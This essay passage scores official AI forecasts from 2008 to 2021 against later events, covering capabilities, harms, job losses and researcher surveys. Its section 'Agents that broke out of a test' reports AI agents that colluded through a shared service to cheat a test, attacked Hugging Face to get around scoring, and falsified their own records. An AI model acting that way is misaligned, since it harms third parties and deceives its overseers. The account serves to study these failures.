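Elsewhere JASON was more open-minded. One of its illustrations is a street scene with an accordion player. No machine in 2017 could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in his tip bag, and doing so seemed to require general intelligence. But the scientists thought it "by no means impossible" that a network could learn to do this from a large enough record of human behaviour. Current chatbots can discuss a photograph in this way, and they learned to do so mostly from very large amounts of data, as JASON had suggested.

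JASON also described language models but made no forecast about them. In a tutorial on networks that process sequences, it explained how to train a network to predict the next word, and added that the trained network can use what it has read to translate a sentence or answer questions about it. GPT-3 was trained in essentially the same way, though it used a different type of network.

The chapter on hardware comes closest to explaining AI's progress over the next decade. The scientists wrote that larger networks and more training data improve accuracy, and that the available computing power limits both. Doubling the network and the data together quadruples the training time. They estimated that training a network took between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or one day to three years on a single graphics processor of the time. OpenAI used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations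 to train GPT-3, which would have taken the same processor about a thousand years.

Better chips account for only part of the difference. JASON expected each new generation of chips to be only about 20% more energy-efficient, compared with 180% in earlier decades, and expected most of the gains to come from better chip designs and leaner networks. Spending grew much faster. In 2017 researchers typically sized a network so that 8 to 16 processors could train it within two weeks, and the largest cluster of graphics processors that JASON mentioned had 128. By 2020 Microsoft had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000. A forecaster who assumes that a research group's budget is fixed will badly misjudge the size of its models, even with an accurate forecast of chip progress.

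JASON made one plain error about its own time, writing that policy limited self-driving cars more than technology did. Arizona had welcomed driverless testing since 2015, yet Waymo did not open its Phoenix service to the general public until 2020. The National Science and Technology Council had judged the difficulty better three months earlier. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a machine must handle many rare situations correctly to match them, and its developers need examples of those situations to train it.

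JASON did well at predicting which lines of research would stall. It listed five that it did not expect to advance sharply soon, including hand-written rules, attempts to capture expert judgment, and systems modelled on how the brain thinks. The big advances since then have come from large networks that learn from data. JASON also expected deep learning to become one component of more complicated hybrid systems. This was half right, since an AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software tools, but a single very large network handles most of the reasoning.

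The scientists thought the hardest problem was making neural networks reliable enough for weapons. They showed a picture of a panda that a network recognised with 57.7% confidence. After researchers made a change too small for a person to see, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON thought that errors like this might be intrinsic to networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and developers still cannot rule them out.

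### Parliament, the OECD and the US commission

The House of Lords report *AI in the UK* (2018) named deep learning, data and computer processing power as the causes of the AI boom. It advised Britain to look beyond "the current data-intensive focus on deep learning" and invest in less researched areas. This was sensible advice on spreading research money but a poor view of where progress would come from, because the next four years of progress came from deep learning, more data and more processing power.

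On the long term, the peers wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They gave no date or probability. The day after their report came out, the Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), which criticised them for brushing aside superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass human abilities. That response also gave no forecast that could be checked later.

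The report opens with the committee's own picture of AI, a scenario describing a day in an ordinary citizen's life. An MP says that someone has faked a video of her, a scam email imitates a husband's writing style, a clinic reads a chest X-ray on the spot, and a helpful woman at the bank turns out to be software. Most of this is now familiar, but footnotes tie each event to products or research that existed in 2018, so the scenario was not much of a prediction. Its weakness is that each of its roughly fifteen AI systems does only one job. Nobody asks a single program to explain the X-ray, answer the email and summarise the legal papers, as a chatbot user might today.

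The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Artificial Intelligence in Society* in June 2019. It attributed AI's recent growth to machine learning, large data sets, and cloud computing and the capacity it provided. It classed even the most advanced systems, such as AlphaGo, as narrow. It reported that views on AGI varied widely and that AGI might arrive some time in the 21st century. That range includes both 2027 and 2099, which makes it too wide to guide government decisions. The OECD had good reason to be vague, since dozens of countries had to be comfortable with the text. But the passage on AGI gave no indication that language models might matter to the question, although GPT-2 had appeared that February.

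The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. In the chapter "Artificial Intelligence in Context", the commissioners cited the GPT-3 paper and wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text was "almost indistinguishable from human prose". They also saw "no AI slowdown in sight", which was right.

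The report's account of AI's limits lagged behind one of its own examples. One footnote listed the weaknesses of machine learning, including that it trains for narrow tasks, does not generalise to related problems and needs large amounts of labelled data. Two footnotes later, the report cited GPT-3, which had learned from ordinary text without labels and could do many tasks it had not specifically trained for.

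The commissioners treated common-sense reasoning as unsolved, and GPT-3 had not solved it. They wrote that research over the coming decade would "likely" centre on building existing knowledge into AI systems, new ways of learning, and systems that are more robust, general and trustworthy. They put teamwork between people and machines at the forefront. They described computing power as one layer of a "stack" that also included talent, data, algorithms, applications and integration, and ranked talent as the most essential layer. Their main directions for research did not include making models larger.

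### The statements scored

| Report | Statement | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Machines with broad human-level intelligence are "very unlikely" by October 2036 | Open | 0.016 if they do not arrive, 0.766 if they do |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Machines will exceed people on more and more tasks | True | Too safe to show skill |
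| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | One method for many tasks, and transfer between tasks, would be signs of approaching general AI | Both signs have appeared | No date or probability |
| JASON, 2017 | Policy limits self-driving cars more than technology does | False when written | 0.941, if a flat statement means 97% |
| JASON, 2017 | Deep learning "may" affect AGI only modestly | Contradicted by language models | No date or probability |
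| JASON, 2017 | Five older lines of research are not about to leap forward | Mostly right | No date or probability |
| House of Lords, 2018 | AI's real opportunities and risks are far more mundane than superintelligence | Disputed | No date or probability |
| OECD, 2019 | AGI may arrive during the 21st century | Open | No probability |
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | No slowdown is in sight | True | No date |
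| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | Research to about 2031 will "likely" centre on knowledge, new ways of learning and robustness | Open; larger models have been at least as important | 0.106 if true, 0.456 if false |

Only the self-driving statement can receive a final score, and it describes conditions in 2017, so an average would be meaningless. The five reports, written by well-informed people and published over five years, contain only two statements about the future that include both a probability word and a date.

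### China's plan and the difference between a target and a forecast

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council published in July 2017, looks much easier to score because it sets goals for three dates. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI technology and applications and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, it was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory, reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications, and have a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it is to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

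A forecast states what its writer believes will happen, while a target states what a government wants to happen and intends to bring about. The government can affect the outcome by spending money, changing rules or counting more companies as AI companies, and officials responsible for meeting the target have a reason to count generously. A country may also miss its target for lack of money or will, which reveals little about anyone's foresight. Even so, a target implies a forecast that the goal is within reach if the government tries.

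China's goal of an AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 shows the difference between a target and a forecast. A Chinese state research institute put the industry at about 300 billion yuan that year, though its definition may not match the plan's. That is a success for a planner, but "more than 150 billion" would have been a poor forecast, though a true one, because the real figure was about double. SRI's analysts overestimated the size of the 2015 robot market by a similar factor, and that counts as an error because they were offering an estimate.

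The technology goal for 2020 is harder to judge. Chinese companies were among the best in the world at face and speech recognition, but China was behind in large language models, the field that turned out to matter most. No Chinese laboratory had a match for GPT-3 in 2020, though several announced models of similar size the following year.

China met the 2025 industry goal early, since its officials already put the core industry above 400 billion yuan by 2022. It also appears to have met the goal of reaching a world-leading level in some technologies. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. The strongest general models at the end of 2025 were still American, but the goal was to lead only in some areas. Whether China achieved "major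 breakthroughs in basic theory" is a matter of judgment.

None of this shows that the State Council foresaw AI's course in 2017, because its goals would have been just as achievable if progress had continued in face recognition and never reached language models. The State Council was right that AI deserved a national effort, and its plan set dates by which others could check the results, which the Western reports mostly avoided.

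### What specialist knowledge improved

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported that machines could write almost like people. The chart in *Global Trends 2040*, published the same month, showed single-purpose systems and then artificial general intelligence, with nothing between them. An official who read only the commission's report would have been much less surprised by ChatGPT than one who read only *Global Trends 2040*.

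In January 2017 the general outlook *Paradox of Progress* warned that automation could change industries faster than economies could adjust. It anticipated the direction of events at least as well as the JASON report did, and it covered effects on civilian work, which were outside JASON's brief. The JASON report was far better on what makes AI improve.

Expert knowledge did not help with timing. None of the specialist reports gave a probability that a particular AI ability would arrive by a specific date within ten years, so readers could not tell whether to prepare for 2020 or 2035. On AGI, the specialists may have done worse than the generalists. The National Intelligence Council's "unclear" gave officials no guidance, but the White House's "very unlikely" implied that they probably had twenty years.

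JASON's report already contained the material for a better forecast. Page 25 explains how a network learns language by predicting the next word, and page 42 explains that networks improve as they grow, within the limits of computing power. The report does not connect these points or discuss what a next-word model could do with a thousand times the computing power. OpenAI tried something close to that and published the results in May 2020.

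## What the reports said about the risks of AI

Official outlooks that gave few dates or probabilities for what AI would be able to do more readily described the harm it might cause. A reader can check even a vague warning by comparing the year an official outlook first named the harm with the year the harm appeared on a large scale.

The table does this for ten harms. Its first dates come from the US and UK trend reports, SRI's 2008 paper, and the AI reports of 2016 to 2021, including the Executive Office of the President's report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). An earlier mention in another official document could move a date back. The dates in the last column are more open to argument, because most harms grow gradually.

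| Harm | First named | What the writers said | At scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2007, UK Ministry of Defence | Unmanned weapons could kill without human intervention, which raises legal and ethical problems | Partly, from about 2024 in Ukraine |
| Terrorist use of drones | 2008, SRI for the National Intelligence Council | Could emerge by 2025 | 2016–17, Islamic State in Iraq |
| Surveillance | 2008, SRI | Combined sensor data may breach protection against searches | About 2017, Xinjiang |
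| Job loss | 2008, SRI | Robots could hurt lower-income service workers | From about 2023 among young people in some desk jobs; disputed |
| Bias | October 2016, National Science and Technology Council | Automated decisions may treat people unfairly | Already present |
| Systems acting against their developers' wishes | October 2016, National Science and Technology Council | Superintelligent machines might escape human control | July 2026 |
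| Concentration of power | December 2016, Executive Office of the President | The gains could go to a select few | From about 2023 in AI chips; wider effects disputed |
| Faked video | April 2018, House of Lords | Someone fakes a video of an MP | From late 2017 |
| AI-assisted hacking | April 2018, House of Lords | Criminals could use AI in cyberattacks | From 2025 |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Absent from the US technology chapters of 2012 and 2021 | Nothing | From about 2023 |

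### Drones, sensors and weapons

The drone warning is the clearest success. SRI's analysts wrote in 2008 that terrorists could be using unmanned systems by 2025, because simple robot platforms would become much easier to get. In October 2016 a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and within months the group was dropping grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul from hobby quadcopters. The analysts were right about the harm, the period and the reason, though Hezbollah had already flown an unmanned aircraft over Israel in 2004. The drones also needed hardly any AI, because a person steered them, so the success is weak evidence of foresight about AI.

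The reports also raised surveillance early, though under headings other than AI. In their chapter on the Internet of Things, SRI's analysts warned that combining data from huge numbers of sensors might be incompatible with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. In 2012 the National Intelligence Council wrote in its discussion of big data that fear of an "Orwellian surveillance state" might lead citizens to press governments to restrict or dismantle such systems. Six months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data the US government was collecting. Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015.

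The same passage includes one of the few warnings with a probability word. The council wrote that many authoritarian governments "probably will try" to use big data systems to control their opponents further. By about 2017, police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang were feeding camera footage, phone data and checkpoint records into a system that picked out people to investigate. Russia later used face recognition to find protesters, and Iran used it to identify women without headscarves. If "probably" is taken as 0.643, as in the tractor forecast, the warning scores 0.128, which is better than a constant guess of 50%. But it was a fairly safe prediction in 2012, when Beijing already censored the internet heavily.

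The US outlooks were slower than the US military to address the risks of autonomous weapons. SRI's analysts treated greater autonomy in military systems mainly as an American advantage, and in one of their scenarios unmanned systems significantly reduce US combat deaths by 2020. In November 2012 the Defense Department issued a directive meant to reduce the risk that autonomous weapons would attack the wrong targets. *Global Trends 2030* came out the next month, and its passage on military robots discusses keeping soldiers out of danger and needing fewer of them. The National Intelligence Council warned in 2021 that AI in warfare raises the risk of "unintended engagement or escalation".

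Autonomous weapons may already have caused harm. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used attack drones that could engage targets without a link to an operator, although nobody has established that any of them did so. By 2024, both sides in the war in Ukraine had drones that could steer themselves over the last stretch to a target after jamming cut the pilot's connection.

### Harms that officials noticed late or missed

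The government AI reports discussed bias and faked video only after both had appeared. White House staff had warned about discrimination by automated systems in a 2014 review of big data, but the AI reports did not discuss it until October 2016. Five months earlier, the news organisation ProPublica had reported on a risk score used by American courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score was almost twice as likely to label black people high-risk as white people. Face-swapped videos spread online from late 2017, a few months before the House of Lords described a faked MP.

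In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President forecast that AI could concentrate power. It reasoned that information technology markets tend to be "winner-take-most", and that if higher productivity did not raise wages, the gains from AI could go to an even smaller group than highly skilled workers. But it presented this as one possibility, and thought it most plausible that a wide range of workers would get higher pay and more leisure. Seven years later, Nvidia was selling most of the world's advanced AI chips.

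The reports largely missed emotional reliance on chatbots. SRI's analysts worried that dependence on domestic robots might increase obesity. Computerworld came closer in its November 2008 coverage of *Global Trends 2025*, which mentioned a recent book by a British AI researcher who predicted that people would fall in love with robots and marry them by 2050. The article noted that the National Intelligence Council had not addressed the possibility.

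In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. *Global Trends 2040* covers privacy, faked media and social tension in some detail in its technology chapter, but leaves out emotional attachment to AI. The share of users affected is small and attachment isn't always harmful, but the number of people is large enough to make this an omission.

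### Who would lose their jobs

Worry about automation predates all these reports. A commission that Congress and President Johnson set up reported on automation in 1966. The 2008 and 2012 outlooks also gave a view of who would suffer from it.

SRI's analysts expected care robots and other domestic machines to affect lower-income service workers. *Global Trends 2025*, published later in 2008, said that robots could "disrupt unskilled labor markets" and change immigration patterns. It rated such robots as possible or plausible by 2025, a weaker category than probable. Within about a week, Computerworld reported that robots would be advanced enough by 2025 to take over low-skilled jobs, such as serving at a fast-food counter. In 2012 the National Intelligence Council instead described a threat to low- and semi-skilled factory workers in rich countries, and added that robots might hold down wages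 in developing countries by replacing manual labour in industries such as electronics.

Service robots had not disrupted unskilled work by the end of 2025. The council wrote only that they "could", so its claim isn't false, but an official who planned for that disruption would have prepared for the wrong problem.

#### The White House estimates of 2016

The Executive Office of the President reported estimates that between 9% and 47% of jobs were at risk from automation over the next decade or two. The high figure came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who used a statistical model together with experts' judgments of which occupations a computer could do. The low figure came from a study for the OECD that looked at the separate tasks within each job and concluded that few jobs consisted entirely of work machines could take over. For comparison, the Executive Office noted that about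 6% of US jobs ordinarily disappear every three months, while slightly more are created.

In both studies, the workers most at risk from automation were those with low pay and little education. Using Frey and Osborne's results, the White House economists wrote that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31% of those paying $20 to $40, and 4% of those paying more. Their chart labels the same numbers as the median probability of automation, a different quantity, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. In the OECD study, 44% of American workers without a high school diploma held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree.

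The most detailed estimate covered six kinds of driving job. For each kind, the economists estimated the share of jobs that driverless vehicles would threaten or substantially alter. They gave a low share to work that involves much besides driving, such as that of school bus drivers, who also look after children.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2015 | Share affected | Jobs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1.68 million | 80–100% | 1.34–1.68 million |
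| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special bus drivers | 506,000 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed ride-service drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 169,000 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |
| All six | 3.72 million | 59–83% | 2.2–3.1 million |

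The economists said that the changes might take years or decades, and that their estimate did not subtract any new jobs. Because the estimate has no deadline, it can't be proved wrong yet, but so far it looks premature. More than half of the affected jobs are in heavy trucking, where the number of drivers had risen to about two million by 2023. The first regular driverless freight runs on US highways began only in 2025, with a handful of trucks. Robotaxis already threaten the much smaller group of taxi and ride-service drivers in the cities they serve. The economists' expectation that automation would affect drivers sooner than housecleaners has held up well. They reasoned that cleaning a house is a less clearly specified job than reaching a destination.

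The reports were less accurate about office work. They predicted that jobs requiring manual dexterity, creativity, social skills or general knowledge would thrive. Dexterity still protects workers well, as the slow progress of household robots shows. But language models can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so creativity and general knowledge protect workers much less than they did in 2016. Frey and Osborne had estimated the chance of automation at 79% for heavy truck drivers, 55% for customer service staff and 4% for software application developers.

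#### The evidence in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest recent study, used payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. However, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, and dismissals played a smaller part. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks, and was flat or rising where it mostly assists people.

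SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, says the clearest cases in that research are software developers and customer service representatives. Older workers in both occupations held steady or gained.

The White House ranking by wage therefore looks partly right for customer service and wrong for software, where pay is usually well above $40 an hour. The economists' categories also left out age and experience, which seem to matter more than pay. The study the White House relied on gave each occupation a single probability, so a senior developer and a new graduate in the same occupation got the same one.

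This evidence does not settle how much of the gap AI caused. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* describes its findings as early indicators rather than causal estimates. The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and allow for higher interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they allow for education, and part of it opened before generative AI. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

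*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates from June to August 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop is missing from the first study's exposed occupations but is not unemployed in the second.

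Other researchers cited by SIEPR have found a pattern similar to that in the payroll data, with weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and the UK from 2022. If AI is the cause, the people affected so far are beginners in desk jobs, a group that none of the 2008, 2012 or 2016 reports singled out.

### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether they can break into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them began looking for other ways to pass. They found they could leave each other messages through a shared software service. Over the next few days about 1,200 agents posted more than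 70,000 messages and files there, many of them about ways to cheat. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built. They joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to alter their own records, and about 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

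The counts are estimates. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records to study, so they relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information from the text, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigation also left out earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. These limits could change the counts, but probably not the main finding that agents cooperated in an attack their developer had not authorised.

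*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, was probably the first official outlook to discuss loss of control. The National Science and Technology Council described a fear that AI systems would design ever better AI systems until people could no longer understand or control them, and that in the worst case humanity would become extinct. The Council concluded that this concern should have little effect on current policy, and that the best way to prepare for it was to deal with present safety and security problems.

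That advice has held up better than the same report's forecast that broad human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years. Good security work might have prevented the ordinary faults involved in the break-in, including broken tasks and a shared service that let supposedly isolated agents communicate. But a reader who took "little effect on current policy" as the main message would have had no reason to check for such faults because of AI.

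The House of Lords played down superintelligence in 2018. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council listed "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It described these risks as unlikely, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but did not say what runaway AI would look like.

The July incident did not come close to ending human control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of the activity stopped within days as their runs ended. The officials had described a catastrophe caused by machines far more intelligent than people, so their warnings did not help people recognise a smaller failure by systems that were still worse than people at much ordinary work.

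Researchers already knew how such a failure could start. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. In December 2016, the month of the White House jobs report, OpenAI described a program trained on a boat-racing game that went round in circles hitting the same targets because that earned more points than finishing the race. An official could have written a useful warning in 2017 by asking what a much more capable system might do to improve its score.

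## What other forecasters expected at the same time

Government forecasters missed much of AI's progress, but that reflects poorly on them only if others did better with the same information. Four kinds of forecaster offer a comparison: AI researchers who answered surveys, skilled generalists who competed in forecasting tournaments, individual futurists, and anyone who extended a trend in computing power or test scores. Most of their long-range forecasts are about when machines will match people at nearly all work, and nobody can check those yet. Their nearer-term forecasts are easier to check.

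### 2008: futurists and the price of computing

When SRI's analysts left AI off their list of six technologies, in a paper dated April 2008, there were no forecasting tournaments on AI and hardly any surveys. The small group of people who expected human-level AI soon had held their first conference on AGI that March. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most participants surveyed at the next conference, in 2009, expected human-level AI within the coming decades. Only 21 people answered, and people who have built their careers on AGI are likely to think it achievable.

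The best-known forecast came from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, mainly because computing kept getting cheaper. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1997, estimating that matching a brain would take about 100 trillion operations per second and that cheap machines would manage this in the 2020s. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022 performs roughly 80 trillion and cost $1,599 at launch, so his hardware forecast was very accurate. But reaching human-level intelligence also depended on software following once the hardware was good enough, which nobody could test in 2008.

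Kurzweil's wider record is a reason for caution. He rated 86% of his 1999 predictions for 2009 as right. When Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University, had volunteers check them, the volunteers found about as many wrong as right. Armstrong later had 34 volunteers check 105 predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half clearly wrong.

Kurzweil still came closest on the question that mattered to officials, whether AI would be important by the 2020s. He was working from a sound trend, but he missed on particulars so often that his date was probably partly luck. SRI's analysts almost certainly knew of his bestseller. They had good reason not to adopt its date, but also enough reason to keep AI on the list and assign it a probability.

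### 2012: the question the analysts did not ask

*Global Trends 2030* called it "highly uncertain" whether AI would ever help people manage their data. AI researchers were more willing to give dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of them in 2012 and 2013 on when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

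The sample leaned towards enthusiasts. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in the field. The AGI groups also gave the earliest dates.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London start-up DeepMind, was bolder. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with a distribution whose mean was 2028. He reasoned largely from the growth of computing power and had kept the same date for several years, so the forecast was more than a lucky guess. It looks like the best forecast of that period, though it could still prove too early or too late.

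The US council's analysts could not have read the survey, which first appeared in 2014, and could not be expected to follow the blog of a little-known start-up's founder. But they did talk to scientists and entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley. If they had asked a few dozen researchers for a date, they would probably have heard something like 2040, which would have justified mentioning AI more than once in the pages on technology.

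### 2016: researchers' short-range forecasts held up

The White House letter of October 2016 called broad human-level machines "very unlikely" within 20 years, and most leading researchers would have agreed. That autumn Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% chose more than 25 years or never. Walsh notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig were among them. Superintelligence is harder to reach than human-level AI, but officials who heard answers like these had some reason to talk about a consensus.

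A few months earlier, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had asked researchers a more careful set of questions, and 352 answered (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, 2017). The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that, working alone, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2025 and 50% by 2061. A straight line between those points gives about 22% by October 2036, slightly above the top of the ODNI range for "very unlikely".

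The survey also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which sounds like nearly the same question. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2138. The White House was a little too confident compared with the answers to one wording and about right compared with the other. The 77-year gap between the two versions suggests that most respondents had no settled view.

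Researchers did better on specific tasks. Levermore (2023) scored their forecasts for 32 milestones, such as transcribing speech as well as a person, about six and a half years after the survey. By his count ten had happened, and the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Moving every date later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, and shuffling the dates among the milestones worsened it to 0.31. The researchers therefore had some idea of both the overall pace and the order of the milestones. Levermore rounded the probabilities down and judged the outcomes himself, so the score is approximate.

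In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) checked the same milestones and found that six came earlier than the median forecast and six came later. The researchers gave even odds that AI could write a passable high school history essay by 2023, which was right. Most of the milestones that came early involved language or code, while folding laundry and several computer games came late. Government forecasters in 2008 and 2012 had made the same mistake when they expected more from robots and tractors than from software.

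Some evidence against the White House view was already available. The officials had justified their caution by citing the field's history of excessive optimism. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts*, published the month before the letter, Muehlhauser (2016) found that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was in the 1950s and 1960s, and that few experts after about 1973 had forecast human-level AI in the medium term. In a 1973 survey described in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, most respondents thought it would take 50 years or more.

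The surveyed researchers gave the most accurate forecasts for tasks in the next few years, though their skill was modest. Officials could not cite these forecasts, which came out in May 2017, but they were already consulting researchers and could have asked them for probabilities. The earlier dates for human-level AI now look better. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 2040, a figure that the White House officials quoted and then set aside. Walsh found that newspaper readers with no special knowledge gave 2039, against 2061 for AI experts. The readers' earlier date was probably luck, because they had just read an article about a computer beating professional poker players.

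### 2021: almost everyone was too slow

The council's chart in *Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, showed nothing between single-purpose systems and AGI. Successive surveys show that the dates researchers predicted for long-range AI milestones had barely changed since 2016.

| Year of survey | Even odds that machines beat people at every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
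|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which used a slightly easier definition ("every or almost every task"). The study also resurveyed a small group who had answered in 2016. Their date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. The other figures are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The headline date moved by one year over the six years that included the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by thirteen years in the year ChatGPT was released.

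The forecast dates depend partly on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked for the year of a 50% chance gave an answer about 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed years implied 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, shows that combining the answers into a single curve takes further judgement calls.

Alexander found that the summer 2022 survey did much worse on milestones than its predecessor. Nine came earlier than the median forecast and none later. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, they expected a poker program good enough to win the World Series in 2027, but one had beaten a champion in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that people choose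 an interval that sounds reasonable and give the same one whenever they are asked. That would also explain the good results of 2016, when the usual interval happened to fit. His own figures only partly support this, since the typical forecast date moved three years later between the surveys, while a fixed interval would have moved it six.

The forecasters' largest misses were in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would prove publishable theorems by 2066. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the corresponding estimate was 22 years, and the estimate for solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years. In September 2026, less than three years after that survey, OpenAI released an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

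#### Paid forecasters and superforecasters

Professional forecasters also underestimated progress in AI. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI test scores. One test was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by the end of June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%, which they had considered very unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than they did, and thought most of his fellow researchers would have made even worse predictions.

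The size of that error depends on timing, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But they could have foreseen the chance of a jump. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the best score on an earlier language test had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Anyone who had checked a few such histories would have given a much wider range.

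The largest tournament began in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that each side had a financial incentive to persuade the other over four months, but neither changed its forecasts much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what later happened.

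| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

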